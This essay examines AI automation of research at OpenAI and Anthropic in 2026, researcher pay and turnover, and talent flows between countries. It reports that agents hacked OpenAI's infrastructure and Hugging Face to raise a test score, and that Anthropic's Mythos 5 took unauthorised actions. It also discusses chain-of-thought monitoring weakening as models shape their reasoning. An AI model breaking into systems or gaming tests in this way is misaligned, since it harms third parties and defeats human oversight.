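By August 2026, AI agents were working more hours than people both in OpenAI's research organisation and at Anthropic. The two companies still left the choice of problems mostly to their staff. A laboratory might do this because a person chooses better than any AI system, or because it wants a person to have the power to choose. Only the first reason depends on talent, and the companies' figures don't show how much each reason matters.

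### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's "automated research intern" works under human direction, so people still have to define its tasks. When OpenAI announced the intern in September 2026, it also published data on how its research organisation was using such agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

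OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents had become so good at fixing problems with internal software that one support team stopped holding office hours.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

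The agents also needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure counts a small correction the same as an idea that rescued the task, and it covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged successful.

OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Planning makes up a small share of the agents' output, which fits this account but only weakly supports it, because plans take few words. If an agent did all the planning for a project, writing one page of plans and a thousand pages of code, planning would still be only about 0.1% of its output.

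### Why agent hours don't measure progress

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its researchers work. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they produced. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for eight hours and uses one of their fixes, that counts as four agent-workdays. A better model that fixed the bug alone in two hours would count as a quarter of a day, so the total would fall by 94% even though the researcher got the fix sooner.

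Spending figures are also hard to interpret. In a blog post about OpenAI's data, Willison (2026) wrote that the median researcher's daily spending was roughly flat into July and then rose steeply, to about $600 by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may reflect a higher price per unit of text. The rise also began at about the time OpenAI paused some of its most important training, so agent use can grow quickly while work on the next model is partly paused.

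The record number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, and a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments without help from agents. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with these measures because of the remaining bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's estimates of its own speed

Anthropic had published similar figures in June. As of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much.

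Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. It also thought the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Some of the extra output was also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years, but it didn't bring the next model four years closer.

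A later estimate was much lower. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Both estimates could be right. Suppose AI makes part of the research four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part took two-thirds of the original time, the whole project would be twice as fast, because the remaining third plus a quarter of two-thirds is one half. A total gain below two would mean the accelerated part took less than two-thirds of the original time. But the staff may simply have overestimated their own gains.

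In September Anthropic tried a measure that comes closer to showing who directs the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them and how laboratories allocate compute. One result, reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That number depends on how Anthropic divides research into pieces and what it counts as leading one, so Claude could be making much less than a quarter of the most important decisions.

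Human attention is also becoming a bottleneck at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio covers more than the research staff, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 3.1. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to keep track of agents, and hiring managers give more weight to autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise, than they used to.

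Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of its automation, so these imperfect figures describe only two laboratories.

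### Ability and authority

Someone who chooses experiments better than any available colleague or AI system is decisive because of their ability. A chief executive who can cancel a training run is decisive because of their authority, which they keep even if an AI system would choose better.

If OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, joined a competitor, the competitor would gain his knowledge and research taste, but his authority over OpenAI's research would pass to a successor. Because authority belongs to the post, it makes a particular person decisive only if the likely successor would decide differently.

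This makes the 2025 pay packages harder to interpret. If Meta's largest offers went to people in senior leadership roles, as Andrew Bosworth said, Meta was paying them partly to manage. But it could have created those roles for anyone, so the pay would still have to reflect Meta's belief that these people would manage unusually well.

Many decisions require both ability and authority. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled that around 2017 OpenAI saw its results keep improving with more computing power. It then sought far more compute than it had planned and concentrated on a few directions that would benefit from the increase. Seeing the pattern took good judgment, but a researcher with the same insight and no say over the budget could not have acted on it. Pachocki regards most of the new algorithms since then, including ingenious ones by individual researchers, as discoveries made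 in the course of scaling. In his view, the early commitment to compute mattered more than most of the ideas that followed.

Other choices have no correct answer that research could reveal. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but the company prioritizes automating AI research and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. An AI system might estimate how much progress each option would bring, but OpenAI would still have to decide which kind of progress it wanted, unless it handed over that choice too. Altman and Pachocki have written that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (TechRadar, *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*), which is a reason to keep people involved even in work they no longer do best.

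Releasing a model can also be a choice of this kind. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety rules, and restricted its use inside the company. It began releasing the model around the start of September, making Astra the first model with that rating, as Kahn reported. Technical tests can show how well a model breaks into computers and how often its safeguards fail, but they can't determine how much remaining risk is acceptable or who should bear it.

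### Moving compute and stopping training

OpenAI used its authority over research to slow its work in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

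In the week after the Astra restrictions in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as many chips as Astra, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips they could no longer use for Astra. The company's leaders set the restrictions, but its researchers apparently made many of the decisions about how to reuse the chips.

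Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams to worrying model activity and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. So people have already handed part of the decision to pause to software, which applies a rule they chose in advance if they don't resolve an alert in time.

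In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model, although no incident had forced it to. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

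Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him adding that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But in Eli Lifland's model of AI progress, the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

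The two assessments are compatible, because a six-week delay might make Anthropic fall behind its competitors and still hardly change when the technology arrives. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. By these estimates, a modest rule that applies to every new model can delay full automation more than one dramatic decision by a chief executive.

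### Founders, executives and researchers

Amodei's authority rests on an arrangement that Anthropic described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October when it applied to sell shares to the public. The statement lists five classes of shares, of which only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| F | A company whose first members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
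| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

If the co-founders' company casts its 50.1% of the votes one way, the other shareholders together can't outvote it. However, this doesn't give the founders direct control over training runs, which Anthropic's management decides under the board's supervision. The vote also elects only a minority of the directors, while the trust elects the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the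 trust to take over once enough founders have left. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared the arrangement to those of other companies whose founders kept control, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

Several of Anthropic's founders were elite researchers. Jared Kaplan, for example, was a lead author on the 2020 OpenAI paper about how language models improve with scale. But Jack Clark, who was a journalist before he worked on AI policy, and Daniela Amodei, whose background is in operations, belong to the same controlling group as Kaplan. A brilliant researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 would not belong to that group, however much the company paid them.

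Most elite researchers therefore have influence but not final authority. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI development if necessary. Axios reported that one signer, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Gao couldn't order OpenAI to slow down, but Amodei and Pachocki, who have much more power inside their companies, also signed. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which company was in front. Nolan reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that summer, although the security incidents would also explain them.

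Researchers' main source of power is that they can leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. He was back within five days, although the board had the formal authority to remove him. Amodei describes milder pressure from recruits. When they choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which usually become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

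Researchers can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave only if the company needs them. If partial automation leaves a few researchers as the bottleneck, they could gain a great deal of power over their employers. Full automation would take that power away, and executives could then ignore objections that in 2023 would have led most of their staff to leave. Pachocki worries about "extreme concentration of power" once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. The owners of a laboratory might then be more decisive than ever, even though its elite researchers hardly mattered.

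### Approving research that people can't judge

Formal authority is worth less if the people who hold it can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Suppose agents propose 200 changes a week, of which ten have a serious flaw, and people have time to examine 75 properly. If they pick these at random and spot every flaw they look at, they catch about four of the ten. If the agents then propose 800 changes with the same share of flaws, people still catch only about four of the 40 flawed changes, and about 36 get through, even though people may have approved all 800.

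AI systems can do some of the checking. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. As these systems improve, people may spend less time checking code and more time checking that the automated reviewer works, which could be harder. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

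Pachocki sees the same problem in research results, which he says become harder to interpret as AI systems become more capable. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise in training, and that supervision may teach them to make the reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

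People need less understanding to stop research than to steer it. OpenAI shut down its training service before anyone had a full explanation of what the agents had done. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, later described the behaviour as an attempt to get high scores rather than a longer-term scheme. So executives could keep a meaningful power to pause research even when AI systems do work that nobody at the company fully understands. But they can't react to a problem that no person or monitor has noticed. Pauses are also expensive, and executives who can't tell a real danger from a false alarm will either pause too often or learn to ignore warnings.

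This gives laboratories a reason to keep some elite researchers even after AI systems choose experiments better than they do. A chief executive deciding whether to scale up a model needs someone who can tell whether the evidence for its safety is sound, and that person's advice may matter even if they never have another useful research idea. But the laboratory would need different skills from those that made researchers expensive in 2025, and perhaps only a few people who have them.

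Competition makes it harder to act on such advice. Pachocki doubts that greatly speeding up AI research is the right choice for the field, but OpenAI is concentrating on recursive self-improvement because he thinks it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei's proposed waiting period would ease the competitive pressure because it would apply to every American frontier company. People would have two or three months to examine a new model before it helped build the next one, though this would be useful only if they could still understand what they found.

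## What companies and governments did after the 2025 hires

A laboratory that expects to need people for only a few more years should hire, pay and keep them differently from one that expects to need their judgment indefinitely. By December 2026, more than a year after Meta's hiring spree, enough evidence existed to compare firms' actions with the predictions of each view of the pay packages. The predictions below apply while AI systems do a growing share of the research but can't yet do it alone.

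| View | Pay | Contracts | Hiring | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce judgment gains value | Keeps rising at the top | Long, with strong reasons to stay | People with proven judgment | Low, and a departure hurts |
| Firms pay for a short window | High, with a collapse once AI systems take over | Most of the money in the early years | People who are useful at once | Low until AI systems take over |
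| Prices say little about talent | Follows rivals' bids and firms' cash | Similar to whatever rivals offer | Rivals' recent staff | High, and a departure does little lasting harm |

No laboratory had fully automated its research by then, so high pay for top researchers fits all three views. Turnover is a better test, because if elite researchers are decisive, laboratories should try hard to keep them and do worse when they leave.

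### Meta's team after the summer of 2025

In August 2025, within weeks of staffing Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta split it into four groups. One of them, TBD Lab, was a small unit that would build the most capable models. Wired reported the same month that at least three researchers had already resigned, and that two of them had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the laboratory but spared TBD Lab. Alexandr Wang told staff that in a smaller team each person would be "more load-bearing". Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's older research group, left around the end of the year to start his own company. Meta dismissed hundreds of ordinary employees while paying record sums to a few, which makes sense only if its managers believed that a few people do most of the important work.

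Some of those few left within a year. The Information reported in February 2026 that Ruoming Pang, who had reportedly received more than $200 million, was moving to OpenAI after about seven months. Andrew Tulloch, who worked in TBD Lab, left in September after about eleven months. Albergotti called him one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry and could not establish why he was leaving. If their shares vested once a year, both men left before any had vested. Their terms are private, so they may have given up a large sum or received much of it early.

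Meta, however, kept hiring. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab in 2024 and returned earlier in 2026. According to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), Metz reported to Wang, who still led Meta's AI work.

Broader figures suggest that researchers were leaving Meta about as fast as it hired them. 宁 reports that People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted 778 research scientists who joined Meta in the year to August 2026 and 785 who left. The attrition rate was about 19%, the highest of four frontier laboratories. The counts depend on what people write in their profiles, and the departures probably include people who lost their jobs in October 2025. Still, a 19% attrition rate would lower a researcher's value to a firm as much as a 19% yearly chance that the researcher's work is automated.

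Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over the same year, although one of its co-founders had publicly refused to match Meta's pay. Nearly three-quarters of its researchers were new, and the median researcher had been there for 0.8 years. Such fast growth can hide departures and make a laboratory look more stable than it is. If a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 250 and 185 of them are new, then 35 of the original 100 have left, but those 35 equal only 14% of the current staff.

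Anthropic attracted some of the best-known people in the field, including Andrej Karpathy in May 2026 and John Jumper in June. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). This is a risk for a laboratory that depends on its mission to keep people, because a competitor can offer more money to those who joined for it.

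### Meta's models before and after

Llama 4, the last model family Meta released before the hires, was far behind its competitors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the Maverick version 18 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, which Meta released in April 2026, scored 52. The best models from Google and OpenAI scored 57 at the time.

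By November the gap between Meta and the leading model had widened again. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder, which Meta had introduced in October, at 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Muse Wonder scored lower than the older Muse Spark, probably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, so their scores can't be compared directly. It is safer to compare each model with the leader at the time, which puts Meta 5 points behind in April and 21 behind in November, although a point may not mean the same thing on both versions of the index. The November score leaves out Muse Wonder Full, which Meta also introduced in October.

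Meta had recovered from Llama 4 but still didn't have the best model. This is disappointing for anyone who expected the most expensive team in the industry to take the lead, but less so for someone who thinks Meta would otherwise have dropped out of the race.

### Why one laboratory can't show what talent is worth

Judging what the hires achieved requires knowing how Meta would have done without them. It would almost certainly have improved on its position in the spring of 2025, because competitors published methods that anyone could use, chips improved, and Meta's own engineers learned from what had gone wrong with Llama 4. A company that recruits after its worst result will also usually do better next time, whoever it hires.

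Meta's compute was also growing quickly. It spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025 and forecast in January 2026 that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. More compute and better researchers increase each other's value, so there is no correct way to divide the credit for progress between them. Suppose new researchers double a laboratory's progress and new chips triple it, together raising it from 1 unit to 6. The researchers alone would have added 1 unit and the chips alone 2, so the other 2 units of the gain required both.

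Comparing Meta with a laboratory that had the same compute and the same bad year but no famous recruits would help show what the recruits contributed, but no such laboratory exists. Even that comparison would measure the combined effect of the whole team, the reorganisations and the job cuts, so it could not show whether Pang or Tulloch was decisive. Nor does Meta's failure to take the lead show that its recruits were worth less than it paid. Their research taste may have raised the value of a very large compute budget by a few percent, which would be enough to justify their pay.

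### What became of two acqui-hires

More time has passed since Google's deal with Character.AI, which brought Noam Shazeer back to Google in August 2024. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. Google's Gemini 3 model led several public rankings at the end of 2025. By the time Shazeer left, Google's models no longer held the top places, and the company was releasing new ones more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. His departure can't have caused this decline, which began before he left, but the decline may have led him to leave.

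The start-up he left did much worse. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Disney offered only $20 million for some of its remaining technology licences, 宁 writes. Google had paid $2.7 billion two years earlier. This is weaker evidence that the founders were decisive than it seems, because the company had other serious problems and might have failed even if they had stayed. Families had sued it over harm to teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

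Ordinary employees often get little from these deals. 宁 cites an analysis of Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, in which early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money and typical employees' options ended up worth almost nothing. So a researcher who expects a start-up's founders to leave for a large company should value its options less and ask for more cash.

Meta's hiring from Virtue AI failed much faster. The AI safety start-up had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta hired its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other staff, in late June 2026 and let them go about three months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

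Three months is too short to tell whether someone has good research judgment. The episode fits evidence from inventors whose co-inventors died, which suggested that much of a researcher's productivity depends on particular colleagues. Meta tried to avoid this problem by hiring several colleagues together, but they still had to work with everyone else at Meta.

American regulators have started to look at licence-and-hire deals. By one count, companies made at least six in little more than two years, worth more than $40 billion. Nvidia paid about half of that to license technology from the chip company Groq. The Federal Trade Commission announced a review of such deals in January 2026, and the Justice Department opened a case on the Groq deal. Neither had reached a conclusion by early November. If regulators begin to treat these deals as mergers, hiring a whole team will become slower and riskier,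 and firms may go back to bidding for individuals.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is nearly the opposite of Meta, because it began with famous researchers and little compute. Mira Murati founded it with colleagues from OpenAI, and by July 2025 it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. 新智元 reports that it then lost four co-founders within a year. Tulloch went to Meta, while Metz and Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI. Lilian Weng announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because she was physically and mentally exhausted. News of her move to OpenAI came two days later.

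Thinking Machines Lab released its first model twelve days before Weng's announcement. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company conceded that the model was not the best available. It aimed the model at firms that want to adapt one to their own needs.

A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it a score of 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, far above the company's earlier models but less than half of Fable 5.2's 65. It did better on coding. In the company's own comparison, it beat Muse Spark Open, a downloadable model from Meta, on all five coding and research tests for which both had scores, including DeepSWE, where it scored 72.1% to Muse Spark Open's 60.0%. On a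 test of writing fast code for chips, it solved an average of about 54 of 69 problems, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

A developer chooses which results to publish, and Muse Spark Open was not Meta's strongest model. Even so, a start-up that had lost four of its founders was making models that could compete with some of Meta's. The founders may have been less decisive than their reputations suggested, or the company may still have been benefiting from important choices they had made before leaving. A new model takes many months to build, so the effect of Weng's departure would hardly have shown by November.

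Investors didn't seem to think the departures had ruined the company. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of 260 billion yuan, or roughly $36 billion (孙, 2026, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*), three times its valuation in July 2025, when all the co-founders were still there. But AI valuations in general rose a lot over the same period, and companies don't always get the valuations they seek.

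### Pay in 2026

Some of the most detailed figures for pay in 2026 come from China. Allen, a recruiter, told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that DeepSeek's core researchers could expect offers of at least 20 million yuan a year if they looked for another job. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) converts this to $2.78 million. The figure is one recruiter's estimate, and it is less than a twentieth of what Matt Deitke's package at Meta reportedly averages per year.

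Pay in China had risen very quickly. Allen remembered placing someone at a leading start-up for 4 million yuan a year, which was high at the time. Late in 2025 a large technology company began offering core staff at leading model developers about three times their current pay. One start-up responded by raising its own core staff to around 10 million yuan, Tech Planet reported. The immediate cause of the raise was a competitor's bid, since the staff's research taste had not improved that much in a few months. This is what one would expect if pay is a weak measure of talent, although the bidder must have thought these people were worth something like the new price.

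Tech Planet also counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff over the past year, and called the count incomplete. Nearly 70 people left the ByteDance team that builds the company's main models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Many filled gaps there in areas such as training infrastructure and computer vision, so Tencent seems to have hired more for specific know-how than for general brilliance. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, lost far fewer people. Both also make some of China's best models. Stability may have helped them do so, or people may prefer to stay at a laboratory that is doing well.

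If researchers' pay depends on how much cash firms have, it should have come under pressure in China first. 宁 reports that Alibaba's profit fell by 74% in its most recent quarter and that its free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $6.57 billion. Tencent's quarterly free cash flow was negative for the first time in years, although the company said it would have been positive without advance payments for compute. Top researchers' pay was still high in November. This counts slightly against 宁's argument, but one bad quarter is a weak test because both companies can borrow.

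Reports of moves between American laboratories often omit pay, as Fried's report on Metz does. Employee share sales are more informative. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, about a third of the total. When Anthropic arranged a similar sale in April 2026, its employees were reluctant to sell.

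Shares also protect researchers financially if AI systems take over AI research. Their future salaries may collapse, but shares in the company that owns those systems could become far more valuable. Researchers who expect automation soon should therefore prefer shares in the company likely to own such systems to a higher salary elsewhere. This may be one reason Anthropic could recruit without matching Meta's offers, and why its employees held on to their shares.

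### Contracts and vesting

Employment contracts seem to have become easier to leave. OpenAI used to make new employees wait a year before their first shares vested. The Wall Street Journal reported that it cut the wait to six months in 2025 and dropped it that December. A new employee could now leave after a few months and keep some shares.

OpenAI's reason for this rule was that competitors were trying to hire the same people, though the rule would also suit a firm in a hurry. A waiting period makes recruits bear the risk that the job goes badly, and people with several offers can refuse to take that risk.

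Long contracts haven't disappeared. 宁 writes that top researchers often sign for four years, and that some large signing bonuses must be partly repaid if the person leaves early. Someone with a $20 million bonus and a four-year repayment term who left after one year might have to return $15 million, but a competitor could add that amount to its offer. Repayment terms make moving more expensive but don't prevent it, and the rapid moves of Pang, Tulloch and Metz suggest they didn't stop many people at the top.

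### Beginners and experienced researchers

Firms that expect to need people for only a few years should avoid beginners who need long training. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. People in AI estimated that Anthropic's research staff averaged 12 to 16 years of experience. 新智元 also lists senior recruits who can presumably be useful at once, including Eric Boyd, the head of Microsoft's AI platform, and Ross Nordeen, an xAI co-founder.

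Chinese firms paid young people a lot. Allen, a headhunter, said the ideal candidate had joined a top AI team straight after graduating from a leading university and had worked for three to five years. Such people could earn 10 million yuan a year in cash and options. Another headhunter said the most sought-after new doctoral graduates received 8 to 9 million yuan, but Ning notes that no company has confirmed this.

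Israeli companies sometimes hire outstanding graduates with little work experience, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). The best-paid researchers there earn 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus options. Safe Superintelligence's early recruits in Israel included Nitzan Tur, a three-time winner of an international mathematics competition for students.

None of these people is an ordinary beginner. A doctoral student who has trained large models may need no more preparation than a professor, and sometimes less. In China, prospects have changed for people who are merely good. Allen said that companies used to make offers to candidates they would rate 60 or 70 out of 100, and now want only those at 80 or 90. He also thought that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford to train general models from scratch. One would expect a higher standard if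 AI systems were doing the work of average researchers, but it would also follow from having fewer employers.

### Anthropic's plan to automate its own research

Anthropic had to describe its business to investors before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz concluded from its October 2026 filing that the core of Anthropic's plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this. A company has legal reasons to be careful in such a document, so the filing is better evidence of Anthropic's expectations than an interview or a podcast.

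The plan doesn't mean Anthropic thinks its researchers are dispensable. Anthropic is giving its employees Class E shares, which carry a limited vote but no claim on profits. A company that expected to replace most of its staff soon would have little reason to give them a formal say, unless it needed their cooperation in the meantime. Mowshowitz titled his discussion of the company's staff "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing the slogan OpenAI employees used when their board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

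Publicly traded companies routinely warn investors that they depend on key employees, so such a warning would not distinguish Anthropic from other companies. Its finances are more informative. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. A $300 million pay package is less than 0.04% of those commitments. Anthropic could therefore afford to keep its best researchers for years after they stopped being decisive, and their pay might not fall promptly even if AI systems became better at their jobs.

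Researchers at these companies still had a lot of influence in the autumn of 2026. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) described a small group of elite researchers who were challenging executives and complicating negotiations with the American government. Any agreement the companies make with the government, or with each other, will also need their top scientists' approval. This influence suggests that executives don't expect to be able to do without these researchers soon.

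### Where the world's top researchers work

Governments also compete for researchers, although they usually count them in thousands. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Carnegie used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of these authors and defined a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree.

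| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the researchers who work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share who work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share who took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The United States still had a net inflow of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net outflow of 1,729. The United States also kept 89% of the researchers who took their first degree there. But that group was only 13% of all researchers at the conference, so those who stayed make up about 12% of the total. Another 22% of the total work in the United States but took their first degree elsewhere. By this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the conference's US-based researchers came from abroad.

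Carnegie calls these authors elite, but there are 25,677 of them and only a few hundred elite researchers in the narrower sense, so the study can't show where the most decisive people work. It probably also undercounts them, because frontier laboratories publish less than they used to. Google was the leading institution in 2022, and Peking University led in 2025. Some of that change reflects China's rise, but some may reflect Google's decision to publish fewer of its results.

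### Controls on individual researchers

China began restricting its top AI people before Meta's hiring spree. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might arrest an executive and use the case in negotiations. Anyone who did go was supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

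The United States has used visas both to attract exceptional people and to keep some out. The O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science and other fields. An applicant needs a major international award or has to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as important original work, judging other people's research or a high salary. A researcher with a nine-figure offer should easily meet the salary criterion. The visa lasts up to three years at first and can be extended, and there is no annual limit on how many are issued.

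Other rules matter more to people who aren't yet famous. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, for people outside the country. The fee would be 0.05% of a $200 million pay package but more than a typical postdoctoral researcher earns in a year. Carnegie attributes part of China's better retention to a 2020 American restriction that bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers. Such rules can keep future stars out of the United States, because nobody knows in advance which students will become elite researchers.

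### If a country lost thirty of its best researchers

Thirty people are about 0.3% of Carnegie's sample, so they would hardly affect its figures. How much a country should worry about losing them depends on which view of their value is right.

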